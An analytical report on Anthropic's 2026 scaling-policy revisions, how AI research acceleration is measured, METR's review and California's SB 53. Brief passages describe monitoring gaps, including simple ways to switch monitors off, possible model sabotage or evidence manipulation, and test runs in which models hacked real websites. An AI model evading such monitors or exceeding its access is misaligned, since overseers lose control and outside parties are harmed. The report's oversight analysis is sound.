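Anthropic's earlier policies promised a pause if the safeguards for a dangerous model weren't ready. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that promise and sorts safeguards into two columns. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The second lists what it thinks every leading developer would need to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low, which Anthropic does not commit to doing alone.

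The main difference for research automation is security. Under the 2025 policy, a model that doubled the pace of progress needed protection against states that target the company. Such protection is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

A few promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a company with weak safeguards, which is the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in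 other circumstances, but it has not promised to.

Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document in place of the general promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress towards them. A risk report, due every three to six months, sets out how dangerous Anthropic's models are and why the company has decided to keep developing and using them.

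The schedule for risk reports doesn't depend on releases. The reports must also cover a model that only Anthropic's staff can use, if it poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. This always includes models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using such a model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In January 2025, METR had called for companies to stop tying their risk assessments to release dates. These rules partly meet that request, although the public may learn of a model's risks only after employees have used it for weeks.

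### Reasons and objections

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had not worked as intended. It had hoped that crossing one would be a clear event that could persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it found a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness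 than safety. A single company also seemed unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone, since RAND describes its highest security level as currently impossible and likely to require help from national security agencies.

A further reason concerns the incentives behind inability claims. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Anthropic argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. That incentive could give outsiders a misleading picture of the risk.

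This is a good argument, and Anthropic's selective follow-up to its February survey supports it. A company that loses less by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold has less reason to check its evidence selectively. But Anthropic reduced that loss partly by requiring fewer safeguards after such an admission, so an honest answer now also does less to protect the public.

Williams and Freund were initially negative about the new policy, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that paused would also send a credible signal that the danger was serious, whereas a risk report in which a company admits a high risk and justifies going ahead will attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse.

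Williams and Freund came to a more positive view after comparing Anthropic's three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause, which since 2024 had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. The third option, which they preferred, was to drop the promise and explain why. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They still thought it could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and that by its own logic it should push harder for regulation.

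Other critics put more weight on the broken promise. Zvi objected that people had relied on the old policy when making important decisions, and in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he called the new one "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In October, Nathan Calvin included the loss of the unilateral commitments in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied with a list of costly decisions it had made for safety, including the delay of Mythos, as Zvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The two lists don't really conflict, because Anthropic can make costly choices voluntarily even though outsiders now have fewer commitments to hold it to.

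### Two ways to cross the threshold

Anthropic's models can now reach the research threshold by either of two routes.

The first is full substitution, which would require Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the competitive cost. If the research staff cost $200 million a year, models that did the same work for $1 billion would count. This is much harder than replacing one entry-level researcher. A model that could do every junior researcher's job but could not choose a research direction would have crossed the old AI R&D-4 threshold but would not cross this one.

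The other route is "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines as two years of normal progress in one year. If better methods and more chips normally improve models by a factor of 9 in a year, models would have to improve by a factor of 81 in a year to meet this definition. Anthropic has rewritten this route twice.

| Version | How fast progress has to be | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
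| 3.0 (February 24) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Nothing |
| 3.1 (April 2) | Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend could lead to even greater acceleration |
| 3.4 (July 8) | As in 3.1, and also twice the fastest rate Anthropic has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration |

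Some readers had taken the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier than doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the April revision, makes clear that only the rate of progress counts. It also bases the threshold on what Anthropic observes or expects instead of what a single model "could" do.

The July revision made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a company's models used to gain 12 points a year on some scale of ability. The easy ideas have run out, so the models would now gain only 6 without AI. With AI doing much of the research, they gain 13. Progress is more than twice as fast as it would be without AI, which satisfies the comparison in version 3.1. But it is only slightly faster than it used to be, so it fails the comparison in version 3.4.

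Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may well continue at the same rate. That makes sense as a forecast of speed, but it is less reassuring about the other dangers of automated research. A company that would progress half as fast without its models relies on them heavily, so a model that tried to sabotage the company's research would have plenty of opportunity.

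The new wording took effect a week before July 15, the date for which Anthropic's next risk report assessed its models. Zvi thought the wording was harder to parse but fine in itself. He was concerned about companies changing such rules while a decision is pending, which he thinks they should have to justify much better than they do. The change probably didn't alter the verdict, because Anthropic later concluded that its research was less than twice as fast even compared with having no AI.

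### The safeguards Anthropic plans to have ready

Anthropic plans to have completed several "moonshot" projects by the time its models reach the threshold. The projects, which it launched by April, look for unconventional ways to protect its models from the best-equipped attackers in the world. Because the goal is only to complete the research, and research can fail, Anthropic could meet it and still be unable to keep out a determined state.

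Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system to monitor its own staff and models. It would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It also plans systematic alignment assessments, which examine how Claude tends to behave. These are meant to include interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and attempts to fool the company's own auditing methods.

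Anthropic also wants its staff to get better at bypassing its models' restrictions than all the outsiders it pays to report such weaknesses. It would publish the results of all this work in its risk reports and have at least one independent expert review them.

In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic goes further and says a developer should show that its safeguards work. The developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including states and its own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic adds that by this point AI may be doing much of the research behind such arguments and may be able to manipulate the evidence, so the standard of proof should be very high. In its own plan, Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard before continuing.

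The records were incomplete in the summer. Zvi's close reading of the August risk report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes two automated monitors. One reads what the models write for most internal users. The other also reads users' prompts, but it covers only a quarter of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might do something consequential. Anthropic disclosed that there were simple ways to turn monitoring off.

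A company can also keep records without reading them. Models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of a test, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its logs.

### How to read acceleration from benchmark scores

To apply the second route, Anthropic needs a measure of how fast its models are improving. It uses the AECI, its index of many benchmarks. The calculation is simple. An analyst plots each model's score against its date, picks a date when the trend may have changed, and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it:

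acceleration of progress = slope after the date ÷ slope before the date

Suppose a company's best models score 100, 106, 114 and 120 at intervals of six months. The next three come at intervals of three months and score 125, 131 and 139. A line fitted to the first four scores rises by 13.6 points a year. A line fitted to the last four, starting with the 120, rises by 25.2 points a year, so the ratio is 1.85. On this measure the company is just short of making two years of progress in one.

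Small choices can change that result. If the analyst decides the trend changed with the model that scored 125, the ratio rises to 1.98. If the last model is secret and the analyst uses only the others, the ratio falls to 1.62. Both problems have come up at Anthropic. In April, the choice of turning point could more than double its ratio for Mythos Preview. By November, including the latest unreleased models had raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

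That autumn, METR's estimate was also 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reported. The interval is strong evidence that progress had sped up, since even its lower end is well above 1, but it doesn't show whether the pace had doubled.

The ratio also doesn't identify a cause, so Anthropic needs other evidence that AI was responsible. And the index measures general ability, which a model built for research may not show. Model 2, an internal Anthropic model from July, scored only 1.5 points above its predecessors on the AECI, which Zvi estimates is about a month's progress, but it was much better at diagnosing research problems. Zvi suspects that Anthropic made little effort to give it general skills. Such a model could speed up research a great deal while making the AECI trend look flatter.

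For a company that wants a warning, the AECI's most serious limitation is delay, because it scores finished models, which reflect research from months earlier. Suppose a company's models have been gaining 12 points a year, and in January its research suddenly becomes twice as fast. New findings take four months to reach a finished model, and the company finishes a model every three months. The table shows what an analyst would measure, even one who knew that the speedup began in January.

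| Date | Score of the newest model | Measured acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | None yet |
| April | 103 | 1.0 |
| July | 108 | 1.33 |
| October | 114 | 1.57 |
| Next January | 120 | 1.7 |

After six months of research at double speed, the measured acceleration is only 1.33, and after a year it is still below 2. Leaving out the early models would make the estimate more accurate but also less certain, because it would use fewer scores. If research kept accelerating during the year, the measurement would fall even further below the true speed.

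A company that waited for a ratio of 2 would therefore act long after its research had doubled in speed. But Anthropic wrote "observe or expect", so it can declare that it has met the threshold before the scores confirm it, using what it knows about models still in training.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026. The 186-page report assesses the models Anthropic was using on July 15, including those available to customers and Model 2, which Anthropic described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company did not plan to release it. Anthropic had reviewed the model before employees could use it widely, and had begun with a limited trial in places with better controls. Zvi welcomed this, but noted that such reviews were short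 and relied mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, noted that Anthropic was less confident than before because the best tests built from research tasks were saturated. Anthropic therefore needed other evidence for each of the two routes to the threshold.

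To test for full substitution, it introduced CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic judged that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its 85% threshold, because readers could see how far below it the model scored. Three weeks later, OpenAI reported a score on a similar debugging test without disclosing its threshold. Anthropic's test excluded the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so Model 2 could probably diagnose more than 62.8% of the original set. Excluding them also lowered Mythos Preview's score, which makes the improvement since then look larger than it was. Finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research, so a score below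 85% still supports a reasonable claim that a model cannot replace the whole research staff.

Anthropic could no longer claim that its models made little difference to the pace of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products and systems, and that AI had made research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not believe AI had doubled its speed. On the AECI, the Opus models were on the old trend line and the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic still believed that AI had not caused the Mythos jump. Zvi found it hard to reconcile the nearly straight line with the progress he was seeing.

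Anthropic also played down what crossing the threshold would mean. It was most worried about a runaway process in which AI improves AI, so that effective computing power grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10 billion within a year. It regarded a doubling of the pace of progress as a possible early warning of this, not as evidence that the danger had arrived.

The distinction is sensible but less clear-cut than it sounds. In 2025, Anthropic calculated that making two years of normal progress in one year would amount to a roughly 1,000-fold improvement, which is the bottom of that range. By those figures, a company that had doubled its pace would already be at the edge of what Anthropic fears most. The same company would still be far from it under the current policy's example, in which a normal year brings a 9-fold improvement.

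The August report also responded to one of METR's complaints about the February report, that Anthropic had assumed without evidence that AI research would become dangerous before other fields. Anthropic now looked at several other fields, including robotics, biotechnology, energy and weapons, and found little acceleration so far in most of them. The one person it interviewed about robotics estimated a 10% acceleration, and the need for physical experiments was still slowing biotechnology. This evidence is thin, but it supports Anthropic's assumption.

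### METR's review

Anthropic invited METR to check its claim and gave it access to the private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then.

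METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Boston 25 News's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the real figure. Someone who read only the public version in August would have had a less worrying picture than people inside the company did, and no way to tell how far off it was.

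As with Opus 4.6 in May, METR accepted the rating but doubted the argument. It could do so because crossing an early-warning threshold doesn't by itself cause a catastrophe. This time the disagreement was about the threshold, and the margin was small. METR's claim about GPT-5 a year earlier had a 17.5-fold margin. With a true acceleration of 1.7, Anthropic would have been below its threshold by a factor of less than 1.2. The choice of a turning point, or leaving out one unreleased model, could cause an error of that size.

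Anthropic's policy did not require METR's review. It requires an outside review only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed the research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that no model has crossed it, nobody outside has to check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to ask for a review since April but had not done so for this report. Anthropic must also give the full text to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version misleads. Until July, all staff with regular clearance had that right.

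METR's findings came out 113 days after the date they covered, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models.

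## September–November 2026: Research at Anthropic is found to be twice as fast

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research Claude was doing. By then, METR was working inside the company to find out how much faster the research had become. On November 5, METR reported that the research was about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold.

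### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic rates the automation of its research on a six-level scale, AL0 to AL5. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, though none of it was fully autonomous. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the 26% as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, and put the share at 1% in March. The paper's authors include researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

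A share like this depends on whether one counts tasks or working time. Suppose a team finishes 100 tasks and Claude leads 26 of them. If each of those 26 would take a person one hour and each of the others eight, Claude leads only about 4% of the working time. If the lengths are reversed, it leads about 74% of the working time.

Even if the 26% is a share of working time, it can't account for a doubling of speed by itself. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, work that used to take 100 hours would take 74, so labour would be 1.35 times as fast. For labour to be twice as fast, people would also have to do the other 74 hours of work in 50, with Claude's help.

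The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is more striking than the level. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Such projections depend heavily on the curve chosen. A straight line through the March and August figures passes 50% in January 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points does so in October 2026. However, people probably hand over the easiest work first, which would slow the rise later.

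### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and records of code written and money spent on running agents. It also shared historical data on how efficiently it trains and runs its models. METR's team met often with two researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. *Twice as Fast,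 Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The Indian Express reported that three of those models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. Outsiders usually have to date a model by its release, so they can't date one that the company uses but never releases.

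METR thought at the outset that a marked acceleration in AI progress would be surprising, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out and much of the progress comes from adding computing power. It reasoned that some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast to overcome both obstacles.

### Twice the earlier rate

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, in October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade.

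METR's main measurement compares how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's index of many benchmarks. Since then, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user's redrawing of METR's graph, gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before.

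Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's own figure of 1.7, from the Haiku 5.5 system card, left out the newest unreleased models. Other choices change the result more than this omission does.

| Analysis of the AECI scores | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
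| METR, with other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

The confidence interval accounts only for the uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because it affects how large an improvement a higher score represents. Going from solving 80% of a set of tasks to solving 90% is a large improvement if the extra tasks are much harder than the rest, and a small one if they are only slightly harder.

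METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so a scale based on all developers' models would understate its progress. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling.

A single very good model can also look like acceleration. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, except that one model scores 8 points above the trend and later models keep that lead. A line fitted to five quarterly scores, two from before the jump and three from after it, would rise by 24.6 points a year. An analyst would then report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.64, although the pace was the same before and after the jump. With four more quarterly scores, the factor would fall to 1.25.

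This suspicion was reasonable in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview was far above the old trend and had no successors. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that one data point could establish a trend and thought extra training compute might explain the jump. The newer internal models make a lasting change more likely. Even dprkay, who believes there was a substantial jump at Mythos, finds that the data fit best if progress also sped up afterwards.

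METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, then 29 points a year is only 1.6 times as fast. But METR says it may instead have underestimated the change, partly because some growth rates seem to have risen again very recently and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

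### Compute, hiring and AI

METR was confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic trains its models on more chips every year, but it also did so before October 2025. Steady growth in compute can sustain the old pace of research, so compute could explain the faster pace only if its growth had sped up. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures and ruled that out.

It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It judged that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One person said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to write, and that with AI they now try far more ideas.

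If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old pace. AI then makes research about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Employees gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls. In October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers. Under Greenblatt's formula, with his preferred exponent and a fixed supply of chips, algorithmic progress would be about 3.9 times as fast if employees really worked 12 times as fast. It would double if they worked about 3.5 times as fast.

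Records of code are also hard to interpret. Kwa, whose assumptions others at METR dispute, argues that when the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total output only up to a limit. If the amount of code grows by more than that limit, either AI also speeds up the rest of the job, or much of the extra code is verbose or has little value.

The most detailed challenge to METR's 80% also concerns chips, but those used for experiments rather than for training models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company has a strong incentive to buy more of these chips when its researchers suddenly have more ideas to test. Once he accounts for the added chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

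Greenblatt's formula shows how this can happen. If AI doubles the research labour and the company also doubles its compute for experiments, algorithmic progress becomes twice as fast. With the extra labour alone, it would be 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. AI labour therefore accounts for 46% of the increase, and the rest requires the extra chips.

This is partly a dispute about how to assign credit, because by Tadepalli's own account the company buys the chips in response to what AI does for its researchers. But if experiments need those chips, a government could slow the acceleration by restricting them, and Tadepalli thinks his result favours that kind of regulation. The dispute matters less for Anthropic's threshold, because a contribution of 46% would still be substantial.

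### What the redactions prevent others from checking

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In return for giving METR access, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and point out where they depended on redacted material, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

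Outsiders can still check part of the work. METR published the AECI graph, so dprkay could redraw it, fit different lines and get a different slope. Outsiders can't check AI's 80% share this way, because it rests partly on evidence that METR saw but could not publish. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how soon progress might slow.

The missing evidence might not have settled these questions. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its staff nor Anthropic's was sure how to combine them. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Zvi instead thinks METR has a stronger case, and that the report is the part it was allowed to make in public.

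Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a serious reason to keep the methods from competitors, but it doesn't explain why a government or a second evaluator bound to secrecy couldn't see them. Zvi suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

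### From a warning to a threshold met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during METR's assessment. It filed its prospectus on October 26 and amended it on November 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes that week's warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In another amendment on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

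Four days earlier, Cotra had gone further, concluding from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

The difference between observing and expecting matters because METR's figures leave some doubt about what has already happened. Cotra summarises the July policy as requiring that progress be twice as fast as Anthropic's fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, and that the plausible cause be AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. METR's central estimate roughly meets the first condition, and its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase supports the second. But METR would not be surprised by an acceleration factor of only 1.3, so its figures are consistent with Cotra's conclusion but don't establish it.

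In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. In the private version of the same risk report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic did think its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Even so, a small increase in that estimate would have been enough to change the public answer from "not yet" in August to "met" in November.

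In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from the same month, Anthropic says the model has not met the threshold. This is consistent with the filing, because the system card concerns what one finished model has been shown to do, while the filing concerns the company's rate of progress and the models it expects to build. For example, if AI has made a company's research 1.8 times as fast as before, and the company expects its next model to raise this to 2.2, it can truthfully say both that its current model falls short and that the company has met a threshold based on what it expects.

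The inability claim for Mythos 5.2 is correspondingly narrow. Outsiders learn something from it about that model, but very little about the research that Anthropic's staff will be doing with its successor a few months later. The filing is more useful as a warning because it doesn't depend on the current model first passing a test. A company can also be liable for misleading the people who buy its shares, so Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose the approaching threshold in the filing, beyond anything in its safety policy.

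### Work that still needs people

METR found strong limits on what Anthropic's models do by themselves. McCandlish summarised its findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though they described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training. METR found that research had doubled in speed even with these limits.

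Epoch AI reported a similar limit outside Anthropic on November 17. It had given six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the answers by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data center. On research tasks, models tended to recycle existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble recognising which findings mattered.

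GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on Epoch's real tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from the same type of index, which can miss such differences, so Anthropic's models could have improved either more or less than estimated at the parts of research that no benchmark covers.

Still, Epoch tested whether a model can produce finished work that needs no correction. It did not measure how much time models save employees, which may be a great deal even if the models fall short of an employee's standard on every task.

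### Will the acceleration compound?

If research stays twice as fast, Anthropic will make as much progress in the next three years as it would have made in six at the old rate. That progress could take much less time if faster research produces models that speed research up further. Suppose the speed doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The first two years' worth would take a year, the next two six months, and the last two three months, for a total of 21 months. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

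One year of scores can't show whether progress has moved to a new steady pace or is still speeding up, because the two can look almost the same for a year and then differ enormously. When Epoch AI tested for acceleration in AI capabilities, it fitted seven shapes to the data, including a straight line, a line with a single bend (a new steady pace) and several steepening curves (a pace that is still rising).

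METR saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would hold back progress in the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its current view.

Chan, Winter and colleagues examine the same question for a company that has automated all of its research. They start with diminishing returns. As a field uses up its easy ideas, each further improvement takes more work, but better AI also supplies more workers. Economists summarise the balance in a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, each time the total research effort so far doubles, the AI workforce doubles *r* times. The next doubling of effort then takes

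2 ÷ 2^*r*

times as long as the one before, because it requires twice as much work and there are 2^*r* times as many workers. If *r* is 0.8, each step takes 15% longer than the last, and progress fades. If *r* is 1, every step takes equally long. If *r* is 1.5, each step takes 29% less time, and progress keeps accelerating.

Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. They describe the data as limited and the uncertainty as substantial. The calculation also assumes that AI does all of the research, so it doesn't directly apply to a company where Claude leads 26% of the work.

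Of the frictions, compute is where their evidence is most evenly divided. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause runaway progress. But researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions. Tadepalli's argument is also relevant. If a large part of Anthropic's acceleration came from buying more chips for experiments, the company would have to keep buying them at an increasing rate to accelerate further.

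A shortage of data may limit some fields more than others. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In AI research, agents can get around the shortage by trying changes and learning from the results, but a model that needs feedback from biology experiments has to wait for them.

METR's list omits two other obstacles. First, some research tasks may resist automation, and people would have to keep doing those at human speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes this obstacle, but they have no data on which tasks will resist automation. Second, large training runs can last three months or more. A company can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or train more efficiently, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

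Forecasters had considered a large acceleration unlikely before the evidence from Anthropic. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, how likely progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The study expressed progress as growth in effective compute, and a hypothetical panel of experts would judge how much more economically valuable each model was than earlier ones. The AI experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

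The forecasters were asked about a different event from a doubling at one company, measured mostly on benchmarks. But the doubling happened with more than two years left in the forecast period, and METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace had already tripled. More recent forecasts were also too low. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Zvi was surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

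## 2025–2026: Rules and safeguards for models used inside companies

When Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, it did not need anyone's permission to keep using its models for research. California law required it to follow a safety plan that it had written itself. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and it was unclear whether the EU's law covered models used only by a company's own staff. An incident with OpenAI's agents in July had shown that harm can begin before release, but most safeguards against such harm were still voluntary.

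### California: a plan the company writes itself

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, even if they have not released any model.

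Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a company has to:

- publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight
- describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company
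- describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of the company's choosing

The public learns much less. A company has to publish a report on a model only when it "deploys" the model, which the law defines as giving third parties access. The summaries about internal use are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Each year from 2027, the office will publish anonymised information about serious incidents, but the law doesn't require it to publish anything about the summaries.

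According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, companies must explain in the framework why they believe their safeguards are adequate. The law doesn't define "adequate". The bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another analysis for the Assembly. The final law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties.

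SB 53 leaves plenty of room for inability claims. The company chooses the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, tests its models against them, and applies whatever safeguards its framework describes. If it concludes that a model is below the threshold, the law requires nothing more. The law prohibits companies from publishing materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An inability claim that rests on weak evidence could well qualify for that exemption.

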